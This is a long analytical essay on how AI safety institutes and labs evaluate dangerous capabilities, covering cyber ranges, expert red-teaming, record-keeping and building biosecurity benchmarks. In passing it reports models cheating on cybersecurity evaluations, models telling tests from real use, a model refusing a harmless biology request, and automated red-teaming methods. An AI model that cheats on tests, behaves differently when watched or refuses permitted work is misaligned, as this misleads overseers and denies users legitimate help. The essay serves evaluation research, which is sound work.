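AISI learned from the first range what the next ones needed. After Claude Mythos Preview's success, Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quoted AISI as saying that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems, and it planned to simulate them. For Zero Energy, AISI and SpecterOps built a network with much stronger protection, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. According to AISI's *Cyber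 Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to test whether a model could find a way into a network where nobody had deliberately left one.

The range took five months to build, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time AISI used it (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in November. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

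Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists AISI's caveats about this result. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack, so AISI had carried out only part of the plan it announced after the first range. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. An error in the setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, so the success rate is for an easier task than the one it designed. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, so the result is not direct evidence of uplift.

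The scores follow a fixed rule based on whether the model gained administrative control of one part of the network. AISI's other main finding was that the models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in its earlier ranges. A count of successful runs cannot show this, so somebody has to interpret what the models did. That interpretation could be the starting point for a test of this kind of problem-solving.

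### How often to return to open-ended work

No model scored in the middle of Zero Energy's scale. GPT-5.6 Sol scored at the bottom, while both Astra models scored at the top and differed only in time and cost. A typical successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. In its 2024 lessons, AISI had recommended giving partial points or dividing hard tasks into milestones, so that evaluators could see a model getting close before it succeeded. This would help, but it can't keep a test useful for much longer once models solve the whole task.

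Suppose a range takes five months to build and then distinguishes between models for two months. A team that builds one range at a time will have no useful range for three months out of every five. To avoid the gap, the team needs three projects running at staggered intervals, and it needs ideas for the later ones before anyone has seen the results of the earlier ones. Experts who are already probing the newest models can supply some of those ideas.

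Saturation also weakens the tier system. AISI's second tier begins when a model improves on the previous best in a worrying area. If the previous best is already 12 out of 12, the next model can't improve on it, however much more capable it is. A top score should therefore count as a reason to call in experts, even if an earlier model had the same score. The institute would then return to open-ended probing whenever the existing tests can no longer measure a new leading model, instead of waiting for a yearly review.

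Institutes would struggle to find time for full expert probing of every model. AISI tested 16 models in its first year, roughly one every three weeks, and its most thorough tier of testing can take longer than that. A sensible compromise would be to give experts a few days of open-ended probing with each leading model and reserve longer work for models that reach the top of a test's scale or surprise the experts. Ghanem's team made a similar choice when it set time aside for probing.

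Experts are also needed before a test saturates, to check what its scores mean. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cybersecurity evaluations. A model that cheats can earn a score without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Good results in a simulation also may not carry over to real work. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government account of weekly hackathons where staff used AI to look for flaws in public code, warns that a high benchmark score does not always translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

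In another exercise, AISI used AI models to look for configuration mistakes in its own cloud systems. AISI found that the methods with more human effort gave more conclusive results. These included red teaming with a person guiding the model and an automated evaluation that engineers had built for the purpose. The exercise therefore supports spending more human effort, but not necessarily on probing rather than tests.

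### What outsiders cannot know

AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate the results, and it publishes only a selection of its findings. Ilott and Leung add that many results contain sensitive material. Secrecy protects the tests, since a developer could otherwise train a model on the tasks, deliberately or by accident. But it means outsiders don't know how many models went beyond the first tier, how much time experts had for free probing, or how many tasks began with something an expert saw. They also can't tell whether experts and tests agreed on models whose results AISI has not published.

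They also don't know how often experts found a serious ability that the automated tests had missed. The case for running tests first depends largely on this rate, just as the hypothetical institute's gain depended on finding the right area 80% of the time. AISI could estimate the rate by having experts probe a random sample of the areas where the tests raised no concern, and could publish it without revealing its tasks.

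## Running the expert probing so that its results can be reused

If AISI sent experts into a random sample of areas, it would need them to work under known conditions and keep similar records so that it could compare their findings across areas. The organisers settle most of this before anyone questions the model. Ahmad and colleagues describe OpenAI's campaigns, its planned rounds of outside testing, as a sequence of choices about who tests, which version of the model they use, what interface, instructions and reporting format they get, and how staff turn the results into evaluations.

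### Choosing the experts

OpenAI's staff usually pick the areas first, because they have seen early test results and know where to expect new abilities. They give each area a few opening questions, such as whether the model makes scientific work faster, cheaper or possible with less expertise. The outside experts can then change the questions or add areas. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) lists what the company looks for in experts: experience in a relevant field, no conflicts of interest, varied backgrounds and countries, and fluency in more than one language. Technical ability is helpful but not required.

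The choice of testers affects what the later test can contain. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, can produce thousands of prompts but may not understand the answers. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) reports that some crowdworkers wrote prompts whose answers only a specialist could judge, and that nobody knew whether those crowdworkers were specialists. It suggests letting testers mark such cases. Test builders could then also see which answers an ordinary grader can't score. Domain experts produce fewer conversations, but they can explain why an answer matters.

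Many teams have no such experts. None of the 22 practitioners interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) had red teamed language models with anyone from outside computer science. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) cites research showing that most company employees who do this work have limited knowledge of languages, cultures, history, law or ethics.

Experts who share a background also tend to notice the same things, which can make an area look better covered than it is. Suppose two chemists probe a model separately, and the first reports 10 problems and the second 8, with 4 in common. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations. If the chemists search independently, the second chemist's finding 4 of the first one's 10 problems suggests that she finds about 40% of all problems, so the total is about 8 / 0.4 = 20. Together they have found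 14. Now suppose they trained in the same laboratory and have 7 problems in common. The same calculation gives a total of about 11, and they have found 11, so the search looks complete even if there are really 20 problems. Evaluators who want such an estimate need at least two experts with different training to cover the same area without consulting each other.

That is expensive, and companies have few experts to spare. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic had more than a dozen people probe the model's abilities in biology but only two in chemistry. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the tests on a later model, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion about chemical and biological risk but criticises how much that conclusion depends on the judgement of a few people, possibly fewer than ten. Experts also disagree. Anthropic's *Strategic warning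 for AI risk* reports mixed conclusions from the specialists who probed an earlier model. With only two or three experts in a field, evaluators can't tell whether a disagreement comes from the model or from the experts.

There is better evidence on how the choice of judges changes results. In *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), 225 people held 8,360 conversations with a language model, trying to make it break rules on harmful content. Raters from the demographic group that a conversation targeted said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, compared with 41% for other raters. Testers from the targeted group were not significantly more or less successful than other testers. Recognising hate speech takes more judgement than recognising a failed crystallisation, but rating severity in chemistry also takes judgement, so a record should include who gave the rating.

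### Time to learn the model

Anthropic recommends that, in each field, subject experts work with language model specialists and spend more than 100 hours with a model. The specialists are included because a chemist, for example, may not know how to get a good answer from the model. OpenAI reached the same view after its biology study, in which it trained the participants to use GPT-4. If an expert gives up after a few poor answers, the record may reflect the expert's inexperience rather than the model's limits.

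Outside evaluators often have less time. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, says in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. SecureBio already had benchmarks to run. Experts starting from nothing could have spent most of those four days learning how to question the model.

Experts' learning also distorts comparisons between models. Suppose a chemist finds two worrying abilities in the old model in March and, after three months of practice, five in the new one in June. The new model may be no more capable than the old one. If both models are still available, organisers can have half the experts start with the old one and half with the new. Otherwise they can at least record how many hours each expert had already spent with similar models.

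### Which version of the model

Ahmad and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. Safeguards can be part of the model, which may refuse a request, or part of the system around it, which may have a filter that blocks an answer.

| Version | What testers can learn | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, no safeguards | Which abilities are emerging, early enough to influence safety training | Harder to use and less helpful, so some abilities may not show; unlike the public version; may need extra technical work |
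| Unreleased, some safeguards | Whether the model's refusals work; abilities added by later training | Does not behave as safely or unsafely as the public version will |
| Unreleased, safeguards in the model and the system | Whether filters and similar layers work; abilities added by later training | May lack the monitoring and enforcement around the public version |
| Released | How the full product holds up, including its tools | Users already have it |

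The first row has a serious drawback, although it looks like the natural choice for a test of dangerous capabilities. A model that has had no training after its initial round can be so awkward to use that experts underestimate what it can do, as OpenAI found with GPT-4's base model. Anthropic avoids this problem by using a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions but lacks the usual safeguards against harmful requests.

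Expert probing takes so long that experts often test a version of the model that is out of date by release. Anthropic's experts probed an earlier snapshot of Claude Mythos Preview, and the company used automated tests to check that the snapshot's dangerous abilities were comparable to those of the released model. The check is reasonable, but it can't detect changes in abilities that the automated tests don't cover, and finding such abilities is one of the main reasons to use experts.

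Safeguards can also make a model look incapable. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a molecular biologist gave several models a harmless request, to research a method for breaking open the human cells in patients' samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, wrote a report that the biologist graded at 75%. The refusal isn't evidence that Opus 5.5 knows less about the subject.

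Experts should count refusals separately from wrong answers. If a model refuses 6 of 10 questions, answers 3 correctly and gets 1 wrong, its success rate is 30% of all questions but 75% of those it tried to answer. The 30% figure is closer to what a user of that version would experience. The 75% figure is a better measure of ability, although it may be too high if the model tended to refuse the harder questions.

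A model's name is not enough to identify what an expert tested. SecureBio received several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with the same underlying model but different safeguards. With the system's biological filters off, an early variant rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused all of them. So two records labelled "GPT-6.2 Astra" could show contradictory results and both be correct. The date of testing can also matter. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days. One Anthropic model's score for answering harmless biology questions rose from about 37% to 57% in early November 2026.

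### Interface and instructions

OpenAI has given testers three kinds of interface. The first is an API, which lets testers send many prompts automatically and control the settings. The second is the public product, which is closest to what users will see. This may matter more now that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio and colleagues report. The third is a platform for collecting feedback, which can show several answers to the same prompt side by side and ask the tester set questions about them. This platform has a clear advantage for building tests, because a tester who sees one good answer among four learns immediately that the model is unreliable. But set questions also push testers towards a routine, and Ahmad and colleagues note that a chat window encourages more exploration than a data-labelling form.

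Instructions involve a similar trade-off, because loose ones suit the search for new abilities while narrow ones produce uniform data about risks the organiser already knows. If an organiser tells two chemists to look for anything worrying, one might discover that the model can diagnose a fault from a photograph of the flask while the other spends the week on reaction planning, and their reports would be hard to compare. If the organiser instead asks both chemists to present the model with ten failed crystallisations and score the replies, the results are easy to compare, but neither chemist is likely to try a photograph.

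Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than structured ones. They gave each tester a randomly generated assignment that specified, among other things, the rule to attack, the kind of use to imitate and how hard to push. They then sorted the resulting conversations into 20 themes, along with conversations from two earlier exercises with looser instructions, one at Anthropic and one at the hacker convention DEF CON. The testers in the earlier exercises had clustered around themes of their own, such as malicious requests and personal data.

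Their counts don't show that structure gives broader coverage either. The three most common themes made up 56% of the structured conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The assignments had steered testers toward the themes the researchers wanted, mainly bias and medicine. The exercises also differed in ways other than their instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Weidinger and colleagues add that specialists may find it hard to use their expertise under tight instructions, and suggest offering the assignments as starting points.

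Organisers can also leave the questions open and standardise the reporting. Anthropic did something close to this with Claude Mythos Preview. Its experts worked through a guided exercise, then rated the model's help from 0 to 4 and the feasibility of the resulting plan from 0 to 3. They also scored eight abilities that had limited models in earlier rounds. Ratings on the same scales are much easier to compare than free-form reports. But because the eight abilities reflect older models' weaknesses, experts also need a blank field to describe anything new they notice.

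### How much instructions change the results

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, November 2026) is the most direct study of this question so far. It reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 run by people and 190 automated. Their instructions varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text itself: how specific it is about the subject, how long it is, whether it gives examples, and whether it defines harm. The others are the expertise required, the system under test and how testers access it, what testers may do, their role, how results are evaluated, the format of reports, limits on time and other resources, whether testers work at the same time, and their incentives. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks.

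The researchers then ran simulations in which an attacking AI model replaced the human testers. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises and had a language model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (to autonomy, physical and psychological) at three levels of detail. For each of the 45 resulting versions, the attacking model wrote 100 prompts. An automatic procedure refined the prompts and sent them to five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 gave usable results. Another language model scored each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers counted scores of 6 or more as successes.

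| Feature of the instructions | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk | Low 18.3%, medium 16.1%, high 17.3% |
| Length | Short 18.0%, medium 14.9%, long 19.2% |
| Worked examples | With 21.7%, without 14.4% |
| Definition of harm | With 15.1%, without 18.7% |

All four effects were statistically significant, and the main patterns held when the researchers used a leading commercial model as attacker or target. But the effect of making the instructions more specific depended on the kind of harm. The success rate fell steadily for physical harm and harm to autonomy, but for psychological harm it fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%.

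Feffer and colleagues estimate that changing the kind of harm shifts the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). They conclude that a red team's coverage is largely a design decision. Naming a different harm changes the subject of the test as well as its wording, so the comparison needs some care. Both effects are also modest. The four features in the table explain about 6% of the variation in the researchers' statistical model, or about 10% once differences between targets, harms and original instructions are included.

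The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the number of attempts suggests. Some of the five original texts had examples and others did not, and the rewriting preserved this difference. The comparison is therefore between two small groups of texts that also differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge. All the main scores also depend on a single judging model.

The study's most important limitation for expert probing is that it involved no people. A virologist with decades of experience may pay less attention to the wording of instructions than a language model does. The success rate also doesn't measure how many different problems testers find, which matters more in a search for seeds. The study is still a good reason to file the exact instructions with the results and to use the same instructions when comparing two models. If an organiser adds worked examples between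 campaigns, a rise in findings may come from the examples.

### What to record for each finding

The record should let someone who was not present build a task from the finding. It needs at least seven entries, shown here for the chemist whose product would not crystallise.

| Entry | Example | Use in building a test |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | Every message, including the model's first, wrong guess | To see how much the expert helped |
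| Model version and settings | Version and date, safeguards off, no web search | To repeat the conversation under the same conditions |
| Number of attempts, including failures | 30 procedures: 1 fault found, 27 missed, 2 refusals | To get a first idea of how often this happens |
| Reason for concern | Students usually need a supervisor for this advice | To decide which skill the tasks should measure |
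| Severity | Low here, but the skill could help in dangerous work | To choose which findings to pursue |
| Confidence | High: the chemist followed the advice and got crystals | To decide whether a second expert should check |
| What a novice would have missed | The chemist stated the volume of solvent without being asked | To decide which clues a task should contain |

The last entry is easy to overlook. An expert's question often contains part of the answer, because the expert knows which details matter. If the task writers copy the chemist's prompt, they will measure what the model can do for a chemist. To measure what it can do for a beginner, they need to leave out the volume and check whether the model asks for it.

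Ahmad and colleagues' list of what a record usually contains does not include the number of attempts. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a survey of published exercises, found no common standard for what teams disclose. One team released its full set of 38,961 attempts, but teams of subject experts did not publish comparable details.

People are most likely to throw away the failed attempts in a record. Suppose two chemists each hand in three conversations where a model found the fault in a failed procedure. The two sets look equally alarming, but the first chemist tried 4 procedures and the second tried 60, so the success rates were 75% and 5%. Even with so few attempts, the 95% confidence intervals (roughly 19% to 99%, and 1% to 14%) don't overlap. Without the failures, the three successes are compatible with almost any success rate, and nobody can recover the number of attempts later.

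The rate also helps evaluators decide how many times to run each task in the formal test. If a model succeeds 75% of the time, three runs give a 98% chance of seeing at least one success. If it succeeds 5% of the time, evaluators need 59 runs for a 95% chance. Evaluators who have only the successful conversations can't calculate the rate, so they might run each task three times, see no successes and conclude that the first finding was a mistake.

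Even a complete record doesn't give the model's true success rate in chemistry, because experts choose each question based on the last answer and often stay with a topic where the model does well. OpenAI says that red teaming alone cannot quantify how likely a model is to produce harmful content, since it aims for breadth rather than depth. The count of attempts gives a rough success rate for one expert's questions, and evaluators can then check that rate with fixed tasks.

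### Findings that experts cannot share or judge

The most serious findings can be the hardest to reuse. Anthropic wants to turn expert knowledge into automated tests, but it describes the sensitivity of that knowledge as an obstacle and says the work requires trusted partners and strong security. If task writers aren't allowed to read the expert's conversation with the model, the finding may never become a test. Organisers can reduce this problem by asking the expert for a restricted record with the full conversation and a general one that names the skill without the dangerous details. An entry such as "Found the fault in a purification from an incomplete description" is enough for a task writer to start on a set of harmless procedures. Somebody with access to both records then has to check that the harmless tasks require the same skill as the original conversation.

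Experts may also be unable to tell whether an answer is right. Ahmad and colleagues expect this to become more common as models improve, because judging the answers will take more knowledge. Several experts who probed Claude Mythos Preview said it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that it might seem this way partly because people miss errors outside their own field. The experts also found that the model stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps, so they couldn't use its tone to tell the two apart.

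For this reason, the entry for confidence should show which answers the expert has checked and which only sound right. A finding outside the expert's own field should go to a second expert before it becomes a task. The chemist could check the advice about the crystals by trying it overnight, but nobody should check advice on a dangerous procedure that way. Evaluators have to rely instead on published evidence, tests of the safe parts of the procedure, and the judgement of other specialists.

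## Turning observations into a fixed set of tasks

Once a second expert has confirmed the chemist's finding, the evaluators have a reliable record of one conversation, but they need forty tasks that measure the same capability in any model. They first name the capability behind the observation and define it precisely. Then they write tasks that differ in everything except the capability they test, and discard any on which stronger models do no better than weaker ones.

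### From a broad concept to a score

Social scientists have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts one of their frameworks to AI systems. The framework separates four levels that are easy to confuse.

| Level | Meaning | The chemist's case |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people might mean by a word | Skill at fixing failed procedures |
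| Defined concept | One explicit meaning, tied to things an observer can see | From a beginner's incomplete account of a failed procedure, the model names the right fault and a remedy that would work |
| Instrument | Tasks, scoring rules and a way of adding up the results | Forty accounts, each worth up to two points |
| Score | The result for one model | 52 out of 80 |

Evaluators move from the broad concept to the defined one when they name and define the capability. The tasks they write are the instrument. Discarding poor tasks is part of what Wallach and colleagues call interrogation, which is checking whether an instrument and its scores are valid.

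Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The researchers first choose which groups to consider. They then search the research literature for patterns that an observer can recognise, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and decide to count how often each pattern occurs. Last, they write the instructions and choose who will do the counting. This order lets people who know the subject criticise the definition without understanding the software. For instance, a disabled person might point out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational".

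Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often go from a broad concept to a test without first defining the concept precisely. Two widely used tests of stereotyping give only a general definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts. Tests of dangerous capabilities can go wrong in the same way, because a word like "troubleshooting" seems specific enough to leave undefined. One task writer may take it to mean naming the fault, while another may think the procedure has to work afterwards.

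### Naming the capability

The model's success in the conversation about the missing crystals could have several explanations. The model may know a lot about crystallisation, it may be able to find faults in any procedure, or it may have named the most common cause and been lucky. Tests of the two abilities would have few tasks in common, so the evaluators need to know which explanation is right. A few more questions can help. If the chemist describes a flask that failed for an unusual reason and the model blames the solvent again, it was probably guessing.

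Evaluators who have many records can borrow the critical incident technique, a method that psychologists developed for studying jobs. It grew out of a wartime programme of the US Army Air Forces for selecting aircrew, and *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) set it out for wider use. Researchers collect reports of specific events in which somebody did a job notably well or badly, sort the reports into groups, and work out from them what the job requires. Researchers developing a way to rate surgeons later used the technique, interviewing 27 consultants about memorable incidents to identify the non-technical skills that surgeons use during operations.

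An expert's record of a conversation with a model is a report of this kind. Suppose six chemists hand in 40 incidents. The model found the fault in 15 and missed it in 25. In 12 of the 15 successes, the chemist had stated every relevant quantity. In 20 of the 25 failures, the chemist had left out one quantity, and the model guessed it instead of asking. The evaluators needed to read the failures as well as the successes to find a good candidate for the ability that makes the difference, which is noticing that an account is incomplete.

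Evaluators can stop collecting incidents when new ones no longer suggest new abilities. But the incidents don't show how often each ability matters, because experts report what stood out to them. The incidents may also miss whole parts of the work. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* suggests that incidents can complement a task analysis, which breaks a job down into its parts, including any that no incident covers.

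### Defining it precisely

A usable definition states what the model receives and what it has to do. For a dangerous capability, it should also state whose use of the model is the concern. In the sample wording from *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, the people of concern have at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering and about $15,000. Specialised laboratory techniques are a major barrier for many of them, so a model that gave doctoral-level advice on those techniques in an accessible form would be worrying. In the matching test, the model receives short descriptions of virology experiments and has to troubleshoot them.

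Because the reasoning is explicit, a critic can dispute any part of it. A critic might accept that laboratory technique is a barrier but doubt that written advice helps someone who has never handled the equipment. The evaluators could then look for evidence on that point instead of arguing about whether the test is "realistic".

The chemist's evaluators are concerned about beginners, so their definition in the table specifies an incomplete account.

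### Writing tasks that vary everything else

If all forty tasks were about too much solvent, a model that always gave that as the fault would get full marks for finding faults. The tasks therefore need different faults, compounds, wordings and lengths. In every task, though, a beginner has left out something relevant and the model has to handle the omission.

Small variations on one task serve the narrower purpose of checking whether a model's success depends on incidental details. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can do practical work in molecular biology, such as writing a program for a laboratory robot. Each of its three tasks has up to ten versions that differ in wording or in details such as the DNA sequence. If a model succeeds on only two of ten versions, its success probably depends on some incidental detail. But forty versions of the crystallisation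 problem would reveal little about other kinds of failure.

Test writers can also find it hard to tell which details are incidental. They often replace a dangerous organism with a harmless one to avoid spreading risky information. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*, object that the published literature on the two organisms may differ, so a model's ability may differ too. Their benchmark comes in three versions. One names an organism and a place wherever a prompt needs them, another leaves the organism blank, and the last leaves both blank. Evaluators can fill in the blanks with different organisms and places to see whether the results change.

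Evaluators can't just replay the chemist's side of the old conversation. The second message replied to the old model's wrong first guess, so it makes no sense if a new model identifies the fault immediately. Wallach and colleagues raise the same problem for users' messages in general and mention simulated users as an alternative, though evaluators would have to check that these behave like real ones. For a narrow skill, it is simpler to put the whole account in one message and prepare fixed replies to likely questions. Every model that asks how much solvent the beginner used then gets the same answer.

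### Why first successes make poor test items

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had a language model write new prompts like the testers'. Keeping the experts' prompts that worked and running them on every later model takes less work but gives misleading scores.

Suppose experts have written 100 prompts. The model succeeds 80% of the time on 20 of them and 10% of the time on the other 80, but nobody knows which prompts are which. The evaluators run each prompt once, keep the ones that succeed, and later rerun them.

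| Model's true success rate on the prompt | Prompts | Expected successes, first run | Expected successes when those prompts run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 10% | 80 | 8 | 0.8 |
| All | 100 | 24 | 13.6 |

The model succeeded the first time on all 24 prompts that the evaluators kept, so its score on them was 100%. When the evaluators run the same prompts again, the score falls to 13.6 out of 24, or about 57%, even though the model hasn't changed. The model usually fails on eight of the 24 prompts, which got into the test because of a lucky answer.

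The score of 57% is still more than twice the model's 24% success rate over all 100 prompts. This second gap comes from selecting prompts that suit this model, rather than from luck. Such prompts make up two-thirds of the test but only a fifth of the original set. Stricter selection widens the gap. If the evaluators keep only prompts that succeed twice in a row, about 14 remain, nearly all of them reliable, and the model scores about 76% on the next run.

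Selecting prompts this way most distorts the comparison with a later model. Suppose a new model has the same 24% overall success rate, but the prompts it does well on are unrelated to those the old model does well on. It would score about 24% on the 24 chosen prompts, against 57% for the old model, and the evaluators would conclude that the ability had fallen by more than half.

They can avoid this by running all 100 prompts on both models, regardless of the first results. Or they can treat the successes as clues to a capability and write new tasks for it. Even the 24% describes only these 100 prompts. Wallach and colleagues point out that a score can't be expected to hold beyond the tested items unless researchers have said what larger population the items represent and how they were sampled. Experts' prompts represent whatever the experts thought to ask after seeing the previous answer.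 Evaluators who want to know how a model handles beginners' failed procedures would do better to sample randomly from students' laboratory notebooks.

### Discarding tasks that do not discriminate

The evaluators may have to draft 100 tasks to get 40 good ones. Suppose every existing model solves 50 of the drafts and none solves 10. The evaluators keep the other 40 as the test because those distinguish between the models. A model that solves half of them scores 50%, but it would have scored 70% on all 100 drafts. So the score no longer estimates the share of failed procedures that the model can repair. It is useful only for comparison with other results on the same 40 tasks, so the ten working chemists have to take exactly this version too.

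The 10 tasks that no model solves are worth keeping in reserve, because next year's models may solve some of them. Liu and colleagues paid experts to attempt their three tasks, which took 175 hours. On the laboratory robot task, the experts averaged 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had perfect scores in all ten runs. Claude Opus 4.6 did the same on a DNA fragment design task, where the experts averaged 33%. These results are still good evidence that models outperform the experts on these tasks, but the tasks can't be used to rank the top models.

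When a task is too hard, a large difference between average scores can mean very little. Reflection had 20 people write a laboratory protocol, ten with access to its own model, Beam, and ten with access to Kimi K3. Graders checked each protocol against 14 weighted pass-or-fail criteria. The mean score was 6.6 with Kimi K3 and 0.4 with Beam, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, so the whole difference comes from three people. Reflection warns that individual submissions can move the averages substantially. Reading the three protocols that scored above zero is probably more informative than averaging their scores.

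Evaluators should look closely at any task on which better models do worse, since the rubric may be wrong or the question ambiguous. They should also use several models to select tasks, because dropping every task that the current model solves will make that model look weaker than it is. They can also discard fewer tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter, combines banks of red-team prompts with adaptive testing, in which a model's earlier results determine which task it gets next. Easy tasks then stay available for weak models, and strong models don't waste time on them.

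### The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark

The fullest public account of building such a test concerns the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, which appeared in December 2025. Ackerman and colleagues started by mapping the whole problem in levels, from broad categories of activity down to single questions. In a harmless version for chemistry, purification might be a category, crystallisation an element of it, choosing a solvent a task within that element, and "How much solvent do I need?" a query.

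Ten biosecurity experts reviewed a draft of the upper levels, which ended up with 9 categories and 27 elements. The researchers then asked the same ten for tasks that were specific to biological threats and would stay much the same for at least five years, and the experts listed 117. Seven experts and eight people with little or no technical background in biology wrote 2,991 queries for these tasks. Each task went to at least three people, including at least one expert. Non-experts took part because beginners ask different questions from microbiologists. The researchers removed queries that were unclear, easy to answer without AI, or about terrorism in general, merged the duplicates, and kept 1,361.

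The team then collected prompts, the exact words a model would receive, from web-based prompt writing, red teaming and existing benchmarks. For the red teaming, they planned to have people of differing ability play adversaries in simulated scenarios, so that the prompts would reflect realistic decisions. Ackerman and colleagues linked more than 7,000 candidate prompts to the map and cut them to 1,010.

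The most distinctive filter was a check against ordinary search tools that don't use language models. A prompt stayed in only if such tools could not easily answer it, and the dataset records why they fell short:

- the information might not be on the web at all;
- the question needed analysis beyond simple searches;
- the information was probably available but could take hours to gather;
- the search gave a wrong answer.

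This builds a comparison with existing tools into every item, which most tests lack. If a model answers such a prompt accurately and in detail, Ackerman and colleagues infer that it provides at least some uplift. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since nobody measured whether people complete a task better with the answer. The filter also depends on how well someone searched. In a pilot, 15 experts graded one model's answers. About 90% of the answers in the "might not be on the web" group reached the lower of two accuracy thresholds, almost the same share as in the other groups. The model may have worked those answers out or learned them from material the searches missed.

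The 1,010 prompts have passed a test of whether search engines fail on them. The pilot used only one model, so it could not show which prompts separate weak models from strong ones. Evaluators would need results from several models to find out.

### Red teaming inside fixed categories

In this benchmark, the red team's prompts went into an existing structure. The makers can therefore see which parts of it have few prompts and add more, whereas experts who probe freely tend to concentrate on what interests them. Every prompt also has a stated connection to a harmful project.

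Grouping the tasks also makes the scores easier to interpret. Ackerman and colleagues compare two hypothetical models on 100 questions in ten groups of ten. One answers 4 questions in every group and scores 40. The other answers every question in five groups and none in the rest, and scores 50. The second model has the higher total, but which model is more dangerous depends on which areas the second has mastered, and the totals don't show that. Grouping also guards against double counting, where one improvement can look like twenty because twenty prompts depend on the same skill.

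The drawback is that the red team can mostly find more examples of what the map already contains. The plan left some room for surprises by asking the team to look for prompts that cut across tasks. But the map came from ten experts who had never carried out such an attack, and Ackerman and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary might think of a route the experts had not. The benchmark also doesn't cover models working with tools such as automated laboratories. Asking for tasks that would last five years makes results comparable over time, but it also delays adding new kinds of ability to the map. The benchmark's makers recommend combining it with separate red teaming. A sensible addition would be a category for findings that fit nowhere else, with a rule that the map is revised when the category fills up.

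### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test started from what experts know about laboratory work. Virologists wrote its 322 questions, which Zhang described, and the test uses images as well as text. The images matter because much practical skill is looking at a result and seeing what went wrong, and the forty written accounts of failed procedures can't capture that skill.

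The questions are hard even for specialists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that experts scored about 22%, while the leading models scored about 52% by mid-2026, up from about 41% for a model from the previous year. It describes an older set of long biological questions, which OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, as saturated, but says the virology test still has considerable room for higher scores. The experts may have scored so low because the questions depend on know-how that few virologists share, or because some of the official answers are disputable, and the score alone doesn't show which.

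Because the virology test has fixed answers, evaluators can easily reuse its questions with models, experts and beginners. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 60 of the questions in the trial with novices that Zhang described. The Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark has open-ended prompts and no answer key, so expert graders have more work to do for each new model. But evaluators can use it to find where in a harmful project a model helps most, including in parts unrelated to biology. A high score on the virology test is evidence of practical knowledge, but hospital and university laboratories use that knowledge every day, so evaluators still need a threat model to argue that it is dangerous.

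### Findings that should stay written cases

When experts can't yet agree on which capability they saw, a full written description of what happened is more useful than a set of tasks. This may be the case for AISI's observation that models formed and tested hypotheses during the Zero Energy exercise, because the behaviour is easy to recognise in a transcript but hard to define. A test written too early would lock in one interpretation, and later readers would see only the score.

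Rare events are another candidate. If an expert saw a worrying answer once in 400 attempts and that is roughly the true rate, evaluators would need about 1,200 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it again. A program can grade that many answers if the grading rule is simple, but a panel of virologists can't. Sometimes a single occurrence is also enough reason to act. When GPT-4o imitated a user's voice, OpenAI could build a safeguard without first knowing how often it happened.

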